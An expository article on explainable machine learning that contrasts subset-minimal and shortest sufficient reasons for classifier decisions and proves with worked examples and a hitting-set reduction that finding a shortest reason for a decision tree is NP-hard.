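# Shortest and Subset-Minimal Sufficient Reasons: Why the Shortest Explanation of a Classifier's Decision Is Hard to Compute

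## What is a sufficient reason, and in what two ways can it be minimal?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "admit" or "reject" for a university application. In explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make such decisions understandable, a sufficient reason is a part of the input that guarantees the decision regardless of the rest. For example, if a classifier rejects everyone who failed both the essay and the interview, those two failures are a sufficient reason for rejecting such an applicant, whatever their grades.

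The complete input is always a sufficient reason for the decision, but it is useless as an explanation, so we want a small reason. A reason can be small in two ways. It is subset-minimal if removing any part makes it insufficient, and shortest if no other sufficient reason for that input has fewer parts. For a decision tree, a fast algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm can do it for every tree unless the very widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

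In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) traces the formal study of sufficient reasons to two research teams working independently. Both wanted a rigorous alternative to the heuristic explanation methods then in use, which can return an explanation that fits an approved loan application just as well as a declined one. By definition, a sufficient reason fits only applications that receive the same decision.

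### Classifiers as functions

The definitions depend only on which class a classifier assigns to each input, not on how it computes that class. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that uses the results of three medical tests to compute the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers yes if that probability is at least 0.90. Each test has two outcomes, so there are eight possible inputs, and a table with eight rows fully describes the classifier's decisions.

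A decision tree assigns a class through a series of tests. Its numeric features can be treated as having finitely many values each, even when the raw data are continuous, because the tree compares them with only finitely many thresholds. For example, if a tree tests age only against the thresholds 18 and 40, ages 42 and 60 give the same test results, and age has just three distinct values for that tree.

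Write $M$ for the classifier and number its features $1, \dots, n$. An instance is one complete input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, with a value for every feature, and $M(x)$ is the decision on it. Now keep the values of $x$ on some set $S$ of features and leave the others blank. The result is a partial instance, and its completions are all the ways of filling in the blanks:

$$\mathrm{Comp}(x, S) = \{\, y : y_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S \,\}$$

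The set $S$, with the values that $x$ gives it, is a sufficient set for the decision on $x$ if every completion gets the same decision:

$$M(y) = M(x) \text{ for every } y \in \mathrm{Comp}(x, S)$$

Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because fixing more values only shrinks the collection of completions. This makes the first kind of minimality easy to state. A subset-minimal reason is a sufficient set $S$ that no longer suffices once any single feature is gone:

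$$S \text{ is sufficient, and } S \setminus \{i\} \text{ is not sufficient for any } i \in S$$

There is no need to test the removal of two or more features at once. If the smaller remainder were sufficient, then so would be the larger one that lacks a single feature. A shortest reason has to beat all competitors, including those that share no feature with it:

$$S \text{ is sufficient, and } |S| \le |T| \text{ for every sufficient set } T$$

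Every shortest reason is subset-minimal. If one could drop a feature from it, what remained would be a sufficient set with fewer features, which contradicts its being shortest. And every decision has at least one reason of each sort. The whole instance is a sufficient set, so there is a smallest size among the sufficient sets, and some set attains it. (For a classifier that gives everybody the same answer, that set is empty.)

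Judging by the two formulas, a shortest reason looks harder to confirm than a subset-minimal one. Confirming that a ten-feature sufficient set is subset-minimal requires checking ten smaller sets, each made by removing one feature. Confirming by brute force that it is a shortest reason for an instance with 100 features requires checking every set of nine features, about 1.9 trillion in all. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since a cleverer method might avoid the search.

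### A rejected applicant

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use a small admissions classifier with four features: SAT score (below 1450, or not), grade point average or GPA (low, medium or high), essay (pass or fail) and interview (pass or fail). That makes 24 possible applicants. The classifier rejects the example applicant, who has an SAT score below 1450, a medium GPA, a failed essay and a failed interview.

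Darwiche and Ji find two subset-minimal reasons for the rejection:

- {essay, interview}
- {SAT, GPA, interview}

We can see why these suffice by looking at which changes would have got the applicant in. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features whose values one can change to change the decision. This rejection has three contrastive sets: {interview}, because passing the interview is enough on its own; {SAT, essay}, because a better SAT score and a passed essay are enough together; and {GPA, essay}, because a high GPA and a passed essay are also enough together.

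If a set of features is not sufficient, changing only features outside it can reverse the decision, and those changed features include a whole contrastive set. So any set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, called a hitting set, must be sufficient. The pair {essay, interview} is a hitting set because the interview is in the first contrastive set and the essay is in the other two. The set {SAT, GPA, interview} is also a hitting set, with each feature accounting for a different contrastive set.

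The same three sets show that no feature can be dropped from either reason. If we drop the interview from either one, a passed interview reverses the decision. If we drop the essay from {essay, interview}, the applicant can get in with a better SAT score and a passed essay. {SAT, GPA, interview} already leaves the essay free, so if we drop the SAT score, the applicant can get in with a better score and a passed essay, and if we drop the GPA, the applicant can get in with a high GPA and a passed essay.

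Only {essay, interview} is a shortest reason. No single feature is sufficient, because the interview is the only feature in the contrastive set {interview}, and it is in neither of the other two contrastive sets. The minimum is therefore two features, so {SAT, GPA, interview} is subset-minimal but not shortest. Deleting features from it cannot produce the shorter reason; one has to add the essay back and remove the SAT score and the GPA.

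A set of facts about an applicant is sufficient only if every applicant who shares them gets the same decision. The low SAT score and the failed interview are therefore not sufficient, because the classifier admits an applicant who has both but also has a high GPA and a passed essay. This is so even though the classifier rejects both the original applicant and a second one who has the same SAT score and interview result but a low GPA and a passed essay.

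### One notion under several names

Terminology varies across the literature, and some terms mean different things to different groups. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduced subset-minimal reasons under the name PI-explanations. PI stands for prime implicant, a much older notion from Boolean logic. An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if dropping any condition breaks the guarantee. If all features have two values and a formula is true of exactly the rejected applicants, the subset-minimal reasons for rejecting a particular applicant are the formula's prime implicants that are true of that applicant.

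The introduction to the paper by Shih and colleagues describes an explanation as "the smallest subset of features" that makes the rest irrelevant, which sounds like a shortest reason, but the formal definition requires only that no proper subset is also sufficient. Shih and colleagues knew that the two notions differ. They give the example of a student with four favourable features whose admission has three PI-explanations, one with two features and two with three.

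Shih and colleagues also defined a minimum-cardinality explanation. For a positive decision, this is another input with the same decision, obtained by switching off as many active features as possible. Despite its name, it is not always a shortest sufficient reason, because it keeps inactive features inactive, whereas a sufficient reason must guarantee the decision however the features outside it vary, including inactive ones. Shih and colleagues prove that the two notions coincide for monotone classifiers, where switching a feature on can never turn a yes into a no. For other classifiers, they can differ widely. One classifier guesses the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican's record, the minimum-cardinality explanations have three yes-votes, while the shortest PI-explanations of the same decision need nine votes.

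The second team started from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, encode the classifier as logical constraints and treat the instance's feature values as the hypotheses and the decision as the observation. An explanation is then a set of feature values that, together with the constraints, entails the decision. From the beginning, they distinguished subset-minimal explanations from cardinality-minimal ones. Computing the cardinality-minimal ones was a main goal, though they considered the subset-minimal ones more relevant in practice because those take much less computation to find. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) has the same two definitions. In much of the literature, "abductive explanation"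 now means the subset-minimal kind, and Darwiche and Ji use it that way.

"Sufficient reason" is the most confusing of the names because papers define it differently. Darwiche and Hirth (2022), in *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions*, use it only for subset-minimal reasons, as do Darwiche and Ji. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use it for any sufficient set, including the whole instance, and call one with the fewest features a minimum sufficient reason. Computing a sufficient reason quickly is therefore trivial under Barceló and colleagues' definition, since one can return the whole instance, but takes more work under Darwiche and Hirth's, which requires subset-minimality. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) calls a shortest reason a "smallest PI-explanation".

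| Name | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | Barceló and colleagues | any sufficient set |
| Sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth; Darwiche and Ji | subset-minimal reason |
| PI-explanation | Shih and colleagues | subset-minimal reason |
| Abductive explanation | Darwiche and Ji | subset-minimal reason |
| Cardinality-minimal explanation | Ignatiev and colleagues | shortest reason |
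| Smallest PI-explanation | *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* | shortest reason |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Barceló and colleagues | shortest reason |
| Minimum-cardinality explanation | Shih and colleagues | a shortest reason only if the classifier is monotone |

All the notions in the table hold a feature at the exact value it has in the instance. Darwiche points out that when a feature has more than two values, a weaker condition on it may be enough. In the admissions example, the reason {SAT, GPA, interview} holds the GPA at medium, but the classifier would also reject every applicant with a low GPA, a low SAT score and a failed interview. The reason could therefore use "the GPA is not high" instead of "the GPA is medium", which would be more informative. It would still contain three features, so it would not be shorter.

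### What "hard" means, and why the question has a number in it

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input. Here the input is the description of the classifier together with the instance. A yes/no question belongs to the class P if some algorithm always answers it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in that size, such as its square or its cube. In formal work, such an algorithm usually counts as fast.

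NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every yes answer has a short proof checkable in polynomial time, even if finding the proof might take very long. In coNP, every no answer has such a proof. The question "Is this set sufficient?" is in coNP for any classifier that runs quickly, because a single completion with a different decision proves that the answer is no. For decision trees, the question is even in P.

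A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, because we can translate A into B and solve that. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. To prove a problem NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, which is the conjecture that P differs from NP.

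These classes contain yes/no questions, while "find a shortest reason" asks for a set. Barceló and colleagues therefore ask whether, for a given classifier and instance, there is a sufficient set with at most $k$ features. For decision trees, this question is in NP because the set itself proves a yes answer and its sufficiency can be checked quickly, and they prove that the question is NP-complete. For neural networks, checking sufficiency is itself hard, and the question moves up to a class above NP called $\Sigma_2^p$.

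Little is lost by asking the question in this form. Anyone who can produce a shortest reason can answer the question for every $k$ by counting its features, so if the yes/no question is hard, producing the set is at least as hard. For decision trees, answers to the yes/no question are also enough to find a shortest reason. We first ask the question for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ until we get a yes, which gives the minimum size. We then go through the features one by one. For each, we hold the feature at the instance's value, simplify the tree accordingly, and ask whether the simplified tree has a sufficient set with one feature fewer. If it does, we keep the feature and continue with the simplified tree; otherwise, we leave the feature out. For the rejected applicant, the first yes comes at $k = 2$, and the procedure then leaves out the SAT score and the GPA and returns {essay, interview}.

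Subset-minimal reasons have no interesting yes/no question of their own. A subset-minimal reason always exists. Asking whether one has at most $k$ features is the same as asking whether a shortest reason has at most $k$ features, because any sufficient set with at most $k$ features contains a subset-minimal one.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P differs from NP, no algorithm is fast on every tree and every instance, but an algorithm may still be fast on the ones people actually have. Marques-Silva complains that machine-learning researchers often overlook this, and notes that solvers for Boolean satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

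## How much longer can a subset-minimal reason be, and does it matter?

The rejected applicant had one subset-minimal reason with two features and another with three. The difference can be much larger than that. Take a classifier with $n$ yes/no features that answers yes if the first feature is on, or if all the others are:

$$f(x) = x_1 \lor (x_2 \land x_3 \land \dots \land x_n)$$

When every feature is on, the set $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient. It is a shortest reason because the empty set is not sufficient (the classifier outputs no when every feature is off). The set $\{x_2, \dots, x_n\}$ is also sufficient, but it stops being sufficient if any feature $x_i$ is dropped, because $x_1$ and $x_i$ are then both free, and turning both off changes the output to no. Both sets are therefore subset-minimal, but one has 1 feature and the other has $n-1$, which is 19 when there are 20 features. *Unifying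 Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses the case $n = 3$ to show that the two kinds of minimality differ.

No instance allows a ratio larger than $n-1$. Suppose two subset-minimal reasons for an instance have different lengths. The longer one cannot contain the shorter one, or it would not be subset-minimal, so it has at most $n-1$ of the $n$ features. The shorter one has at least one feature, because if the empty set were sufficient, it would be the only subset-minimal reason.

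The classifier can be simple, too. A decision tree with $n$ tests represents $f$. It tests $x_1$ first and answers yes if it is on. Otherwise it tests $x_2, \dots, x_n$ in turn, answering no as soon as it finds one that is off and yes if all of them are on. Our instance's path through this tree contains only $x_1$, so reading off the path gives the shortest reason. But another tree for the same function tests $x_2, \dots, x_n$ first and tests $x_1$ only if one of them is off. This tree has $2n-2$ tests, and our instance's path through it contains the other $n-1$ features. Someone who reads off this path and tries to shorten the reason by deleting features can't delete any.

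This is a worst case that takes some bad luck to reach. If we instead start from the complete instance and try to delete features in random order, we get the long reason only if $x_1$ comes first, which has probability $1/n$. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that deleting features one by one often gives a shortest reason on real datasets.

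### Why prefer the shortest?

One argument is that shorter reasons are more general. If all $n$ features are binary, a reason with $k$ features applies to $2^{n-k}$ inputs, since each of the remaining features can take either value. Every extra feature halves that number. In the example with 20 features, $\{x_1\}$ applies to 524,288 inputs, so someone who knows this reason can predict the classifier's answer for half of all inputs. The 19-feature reason applies only to the instance itself and the input that differs from it only in $x_1$, so it lets them predict the answer for just one new input.

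The shorter reason is "more general" only in that it applies to more inputs. It need not cover every input that the longer one covers. For example, the input with $x_1$ off and every other feature on also gets a yes, and only the 19-feature reason explains it.

The other argument is that people find short explanations easier to understand. Researchers in this field mostly take this for granted. Bassan and colleagues call it a well-established principle, and Audemard and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor. Experiments with people only partly support the claim.

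*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) varied the length of explanations, the number of new concepts in them and how often they repeated a variable. Longer explanations took people more time and satisfied them less, both with p-values below $10^{-15}$, and extra lines slowed people down more than the other changes did. Accuracy hardly changed. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports six experiments in two domains. The number of "cognitive chunks", roughly the new concepts a reader has to take in, had a statistically significant effect on response time in both domains, but the number of lines did so only in the recipe domain.

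A third study found that explanations can be too short. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative from a selection of their words, whose length they could set. They showed 110 crowd workers selections from 100 reviews, containing 10% to 50% of the text and chosen either by the model or, as a control, at random. The workers guessed the sentiment of the full review, and none saw the same review twice. At 10%, they guessed right 61% of the time from the model's selections and 63% from the random ones. At 40%, the model's selections were clearly better, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.8 against 0.7, and longer selections brought little further gain.

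This is weaker evidence against shortest reasons than it looks. The selected words are not a sufficient reason in the formal sense, because nothing guarantees that the classification stays the same whatever the missing words are. A very short selection can mislead, as in Shen and colleagues' example of one that relies on the word "life-affirming" in a review whose author meant something else. A shortest sufficient reason carries the same guarantee as a longer one. The participants also had to guess the decision, whereas someone who asks for a sufficient reason already knows it.

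None of the three studies compared a shortest reason with a longer subset-minimal reason for the same decision. People would probably rather read one feature than 19, but these experiments give little evidence that a reason shorter by one or two features would be noticeably better.

### Many reasons can tie for shortest

A decision can have many shortest reasons, so asking for a shortest one does not always settle which explanation to give. Bassan and colleagues discuss a classifier with an odd number of binary features that answers yes if more than half of them are on. When all the features are on, any set of just over half of them is sufficient, and no smaller set is. Every subset-minimal reason is then a shortest reason, and with 21 features there are 352,716 of them.

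Audemard and colleagues prove that the number of shortest reasons can be exponential even for a small decision tree. One such tree uses $m-1$ pairs of features $(a_i, b_i)$ and a single feature $c$. It tests $a_1$, $a_2$, and so on in order while each is on, then tests $c$, which determines the output. If some $a_i$ is off, the tree tests its partner $b_i$ and outputs yes exactly if $b_i$ is on.

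Now take the instance in which everything is on. The contrastive sets are $\{c\}$ and the pairs $\{a_i, b_i\}$, so a sufficient set has to contain $c$ and at least one feature from each pair. A shortest one contains exactly one from each, which gives

$$2^{m-1} = 2^{(n-1)/2}$$

shortest reasons for a tree with $n = 2m-1$ tests. With 41 tests, there are more than a million, each with 21 features.

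A single reason, even a shortest one, can therefore give a poor picture of why the classifier decided as it did. Settling for any subset-minimal reason doesn't avoid this problem, since every shortest reason is also subset-minimal and there are therefore at least as many subset-minimal reasons to choose from. Audemard and colleagues suggest also telling the user which features occur in every subset-minimal reason and which occur in at least one. For a decision tree, a polynomial-time algorithm can find both groups. In the example with the pairs, only $c$ is in every reason, while each of the other features is in half of them.

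### When some inputs cannot occur

Some completions that a sufficient set has to cover may describe impossible people. If a classifier treats a pregnant man differently from everyone else, for example, a reason has to rule him out. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, check only the completions that satisfy known constraints on the data, so a smaller set can be enough.

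In their example, a company's classifier decides which graduates to interview based on whether they took probability, logic, artificial intelligence (AI) and knowledge representation. It selects a graduate who took only probability and AI of these courses. Without constraints, the only subset-minimal reason has three features: she took probability, she took AI, and she did not take logic. But the university requires probability for the AI course, so anyone who took AI also took probability. With this constraint, the reason shrinks to two features: she took AI and she did not take logic.

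For a second graduate, who also took knowledge representation, the shortest reason shrinks from two features to one. The classifier selects everyone who took knowledge representation and either probability or logic. Every student must take one of those two, so knowledge representation is enough.

Gorji and Rubin prove that constraints never make the shortest reason longer, because every sufficient reason without constraints contains one that is sufficient with them. Constraints can also shorten it from $n$ features to one. Suppose a classifier answers yes only when all $n$ features are on. Without constraints, the only reason for a yes has all $n$ features. If the first feature can be on only when all the others are, the first feature alone is a reason.

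But constraints also undermine the argument from generality, because $2^{n-k}$ counts impossible inputs along with possible ones. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict recovery after a head injury. For one patient, they found two reasons under the constraints. The first has three conditions: the first of seven age bands and particular values for motor response and pupils. The second has four: not the sixth age band, not the seventh, and the same two values. The longer reason covers patients in five age bands, while the shorter one covers patients in only one. Gorji and Rubin see no basis for choosing between them without further preferences, so they report both.

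Reasons of equal length can differ in the same way. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give an abstract example, which we put in medical terms here. Suppose a classifier clears patients for an X-ray if they are not pregnant, and it clears a man. If we ignore constraints, the only subset-minimal reason is that he is not pregnant. Once we account for the fact that men cannot be pregnant, "he is a man" becomes a second reason of the same length, although the classifier does not use the patient's sex. Cooper and Amgoud discard a reason if another one applies to all the same possible instances and more. "Not pregnant" applies to all men and many women, so "he is a man" is discarded.

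I think the objection is right that length is a poor measure of generality when features depend on each other. But this doesn't justify choosing an arbitrary subset-minimal reason, which can be just as narrow. Measuring coverage properly also makes the computation harder. Cooper and Amgoud show that finding an explanation becomes much harder once constraints are taken into account. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* considers explanations that cover reference instances supplied by the user, and proves that a coverage condition of this sort moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the level of $\Sigma_2^p$.

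### What counts as one feature?

The two reasons for the head-injury patient differ in length only because Gorji and Rubin gave each age band its own yes/no feature, so "not in the sixth band" and "not in the seventh" count as two conditions, though both are about age. If we count age once, each reason has three conditions.

Numeric features raise the same problem. The software that Audemard and colleagues used to learn their trees turned each numeric feature into yes/no features, one per threshold. If the earlier tree's decision about a 30-year-old depends on both of its age thresholds, 18 and 40, a reason needs two features, "at least 18" and "under 40". Most people would see these as the single fact that she is between 18 and 39.

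How features are counted can change which reason is shortest. A reason that sets both a lower and an upper limit on age and on income has four threshold features, so it is longer than a reason with three unrelated yes/no facts. If age and income count as one feature each, it has two features and is the shorter reason.

Treating age as a single feature with three values doesn't bring back the simple coverage formula either, because that formula needs binary features. Suppose a classifier answers yes if the month is December, or if two yes/no conditions both hold. For an instance that meets all three conditions, the month alone is the shortest reason, but it covers only a twelfth of all inputs, while the reason with two features covers a quarter.

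So which reason is shortest depends on the list of features, and the count is unambiguous once that list is fixed. A sensible list has entries that the reader would regard as separate facts. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) aims for generality directly instead of counting features. Its "inflated" explanations can use weaker conditions, such as "the GPA is not high" in the admissions example.

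### Features that users would rather see

Someone over fifty whose loan application fails can do nothing with a reason that mentions age, however short it is. A patient may not understand a reason that uses a technical medical term. Audemard and colleagues (2022), in *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests*, argue that the quality of a reason depends partly on who asked for it, and propose four ways of describing what that person wants:

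- a list of the features that a reason may use
- a condition that every reason has to satisfy
- a ranking of the features in groups, from those the user least wants to see to those the user most wants to see
- a weight for each feature, where the best reason has the lowest total weight

For a decision tree, we can handle the list and the ranking without searching for a shortest reason. With a list, we first check whether the permitted features are sufficient together. If they are, we delete features until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency. Otherwise, no acceptable reason exists. With a ranking, we start from the complete instance and try to delete the least wanted features first. Both procedures take polynomial time, as does the procedure for the second option if the condition has a suitable logical form. A user who only wants to keep some features out of the explanation can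 therefore get a good reason quickly, and may not care whether a shorter one exists.

Weights are different because they allow trade-offs. Several low-weight features can be better than one high-weight feature, so the best reason may be longer than the shortest. Weights also reduce ties. The 2022 paper tested them on random forests, which classify by a vote among many trees, using a kind of sufficient set that may contain redundant features. On a dataset about divorce, the average number of best explanations per instance fell from 41.6 with equal weights to between 1.0 and 1.2 with unequal ones. The weights came from feature-importance scores and from how common the words in the features' names are, not from users, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer the selected explanations.

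CRIL, the French research laboratory where much of this work took place, offers explanation software that lets users assign weights to features, put features into ranked groups, or exclude features. Of these options, weights are the computationally hard one. When every feature has weight 1, a reason of least total weight is also a shortest reason, so finding least-weight reasons for decision trees is NP-hard, just as finding shortest ones is.

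## Why is a subset-minimal reason easy to find in a decision tree and a shortest one hard?

We can find a subset-minimal reason by starting from the whole instance and trying to delete each feature once:

1. Let $S$ contain all the features.
2. Go through the features in any order. For each feature $i$, check whether $S \setminus \{i\}$ is sufficient. If it is, remove $i$ from $S$. Otherwise, keep $i$.
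3. Return $S$.

We remove a feature from $S$ only when the remaining features are sufficient, so $S$ stays sufficient throughout. It is less obvious that one pass is enough, because we might be able to delete a feature we kept earlier once others have been removed.

A second pass would delete nothing, because every superset of a sufficient set is sufficient. Suppose the algorithm kept feature $i$ when the current set was $A$. Then $A \setminus \{i\}$ was not sufficient. The algorithm only deletes features, so the final set $R$ is a subset of $A$, and $R \setminus \{i\}$ is a subset of $A \setminus \{i\}$. Since $A \setminus \{i\}$ is not sufficient, none of its subsets are, so $i$ can't be deleted from $R$ either.

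With $n$ features, the algorithm makes $n$ checks. It works for any classifier and is fast whenever a single check is fast. A check is easy for a decision tree, but *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that even one check is coNP-complete for a random forest.

### Checking a set on a tree

To check whether a set $S$ is sufficient, Barceló and colleagues delete the edge that the instance does not follow at every node that tests a feature in $S$. They keep both edges at the other nodes, because those features are free. They then find the leaves that are still reachable from the root. If all of these leaves have the instance's class, $S$ is sufficient. If one of them has another class, the path to it gives a completion that the tree classifies differently, so $S$ is not sufficient.

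This search visits each edge at most once, so a check takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The deletion algorithm takes at most $n$ times as long. For a tree with 1,000 edges and 50 features, that is about 50,000 steps, which a computer can do in well under a second.

The same check works for features with many values. In *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) first mark each edge of the tree with 1 if the instance's value agrees with it, each leaf with 1 if it has the instance's class, and all other edges and leaves with 0. The algorithm then no longer needs the thresholds or categories. It only requires that no path contradict itself. A path that needs an age below 18 at one node and an age of at least 40 at another leads to a leaf that no input can reach, and counting this leaf could make a sufficient set look insufficient. Huang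 and colleagues point out that some published trees do have such paths, which must be pruned first.

The features on an instance's path are always sufficient, but many of them may be redundant, so the path itself may not be a subset-minimal reason. Take the earlier classifier that answers yes if $x_1$ is on or if $x_2, \dots, x_n$ all are, and the tree for it that tests $x_2, \dots, x_n$ first. If only $x_n$ is off, the instance passes through all of these tests before it reaches $x_1$. Its path has $n$ features, although $\{x_1\}$ is the only subset-minimal reason. With 20 features, the deletion algorithm removes 19 of them. Marques-Silva takes this kind of redundancy as a sign that even models considered interpretable need formal explanations.

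### Two orders, two lengths

The algorithm lets us try the features in any order, and the order can change the length of the answer. We can see this with the rejected applicant from Darwiche and Ji's example. The following tree gives this applicant the same three contrastive sets as their classifier, though it may treat some other applicants differently:

- It tests the interview first and admits everyone who passed.
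- It then tests the essay and rejects everyone who failed.
- Of those who are left, it admits anyone with an SAT score of at least 1450.
- Finally, it admits anyone with a high GPA and rejects the rest.

Here is what the algorithm does in two different orders.

| Order | Feature tried | Can the applicant now get in? | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SAT | no | GPA, essay, interview |
| | GPA | no | essay, interview |
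| | essay | yes, with a passed essay and a better SAT score | essay, interview |
| | interview | yes, with a passed interview | essay, interview |
| Second | essay | no | SAT, GPA, interview |
| | SAT | yes, with a passed essay and a better SAT score | SAT, GPA, interview |
| | GPA | yes, with a passed essay and a high GPA | SAT, GPA, interview |
| | interview | yes, with a passed interview | SAT, GPA, interview |

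The first order ends in the shortest reason and the second in the longer one. The algorithm finds the longer reason exactly when the essay comes before both the SAT score and the GPA, because it then deletes the essay and has to keep the other two. This happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders, so a random order finds the shortest reason two times out of three.

For every instance of every classifier, at least one order of trying the features leads to a shortest reason. If $R$ is a shortest reason, we can try the features outside $R$ first. The algorithm deletes them all, because what remains still contains $R$, and then keeps everything in $R$. But we need to know $R$ to choose this order, and with 50 features there are about $3 \times 10^{64}$ orders, too many to try.

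### Each leaf of another class gives a set to hit

We can describe the sufficient sets of a tree more directly. Take a leaf $\ell$ whose class differs from the instance's. Somewhere on the path to $\ell$, the instance fails a test, or it would end up there itself. Let $D_\ell$ be the set of all features on that path for which the instance fails a test. Then

$$S \text{ is sufficient} \iff S \cap D_\ell \neq \emptyset \text{ for every leaf } \ell \text{ of another class}$$

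To see why, suppose first that $S$ contains no feature from $D_\ell$ for some leaf $\ell$. The features in $D_\ell$ are then free, so we can change them to the values that the path to $\ell$ requires. The instance already agrees with the path on every other feature, so the changed input reaches $\ell$ and gets a different decision. Now suppose that $S$ contains a feature from every $D_\ell$. Every completion of $S$ keeps the instance's values for these features, so it fails a test on the path to every leaf of another class and cannot reach any of them.

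So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the sets $D_\ell$. In the admissions tree, the three leaves that admit people give the sets {interview}, {essay, SAT} and {essay, GPA}, which are the three contrastive sets. In general, some of the sets $D_\ell$ may contain others, and the contrastive sets are the ones that contain no other $D_\ell$.

*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) proves this for trees that mix numeric and categorical features and have any number of classes. For every classifier, the subset-minimal reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, an idea that Huang and colleagues trace to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. Trees are special because their list of contrastive sets is short, with at most one entry per leaf. Huang and colleagues and Audemard and colleagues both prove that we can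 read this list off the tree in polynomial time.

The subset-minimal reason that the deletion algorithm finds is a minimal hitting set, meaning that if we remove any element, it misses at least one of the sets. A shortest reason is a minimum hitting set, one with as few elements as possible. Finding a minimal hitting set is easy for any list of sets, but finding a minimum one is NP-hard.

Sometimes the list makes it easy to prove that a reason is shortest. The sets {interview} and {essay, SAT} have no feature in common, so every reason needs at least one feature from each. The reason {essay, interview} has two features, so it is a shortest one. In general, if no two of $k$ contrastive sets share a feature, every reason has at least $k$ features. But such a proof doesn't always exist, as an example below shows.

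### From hitting sets to trees

So far, we have only translated the tree problem into a hard problem about lists of sets. This doesn't prove that the tree problem is hard, because the lists that come from trees might all be easy cases. To prove that it is hard, we have to show that we can build a suitable tree for any list of sets.

The input to the hitting set problem is a list of nonempty sets $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and a number $k$. The question is whether some set with at most $k$ elements hits every $C_i$, meaning that it shares an element with each of them. The problem is NP-complete even when every $C_i$ has just two elements. This case is the vertex cover problem. If we draw the elements as points and each set as a line between its two elements, we are looking for at most $k$ points that touch every line.

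We build a tree with one yes/no feature for each element and one feature $s_i$, called a selector, for each set $C_i$. The tree tests $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_m$ in a chain and outputs yes if they are all on. If $s_i is the first selector that is off, the tree then tests the elements of $C_i$ one after another. It outputs yes at the first one that is on, and no if all of them are off.

The instance has every feature on, so the tree answers yes. There are exactly $m$ leaves that say no, one for each set. The path to the $i$th of these leaves agrees with the instance on the selectors $s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}$, which are on, and disagrees with it on $s_i$ and on every element of $C_i$. The sets that a sufficient set has to hit are therefore

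$$C_1 \cup \{s_1\}, \quad C_2 \cup \{s_2\}, \quad \dots, \quad C_m \cup \{s_m\}$$

We claim that the instance has a sufficient set with at most $k$ features exactly when $C_1, \dots, C_m$ have a hitting set with at most $k$ elements.

One direction is immediate. A set of elements that hits every $C_i$ also hits every $C_i \cup \{s_i\}$, so it is sufficient.

For the other direction, take a sufficient set with at most $k$ features. It may contain selectors, which are not elements of any $C_i$. But the selector $s_i$ occurs in only one of the sets we have to hit, so we can replace it with any element of $C_i$ and still hit every set. These replacements never make the sufficient set larger, so once we have replaced all the selectors, we have at most $k$ elements that hit every $C_i$.

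The tree has one test for each selector and one for each element of each set, so we can build it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for shortest reasons would therefore give a fast algorithm for hitting sets, and so for every problem in NP.

### A case with three sets

Take three elements $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the sets $C_1 = \{a, b\}$, $C_2 = \{b, c\}$ and $C_3 = \{a, c\}$. The tree has nine tests: three for the selectors and two for each set. These are the three leaves that say no:

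| Path to the leaf | Features to hit |
|---|---|
| $s_1$ off, $a$ off, $b$ off | $a, b, s_1$ |
| $s_1$ on, $s_2$ off, $b$ off, $c$ off | $b, c, s_2$ |
| $s_1$ on, $s_2$ on, $s_3$ off, $a$ off, $c$ off | $a, c, s_3$ |

No feature occurs in all three rows, so every reason has at least two features. Six pairs are sufficient: $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c\}$, $\{b, c\}$, $\{a, s_2\}$, $\{b, s_3\}$ and $\{c, s_1\}$. The last three each contain a selector. If we replace $s_2$ with $b$ in $\{a, s_2\}$, for instance, we get $\{a, b\}$, which hits all three of the original sets.

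There is one more subset-minimal reason, $\{s_1, s_2, s_3\}$. The deletion algorithm returns it if we try deleting $a$, $b$ and $c$ before the selectors.

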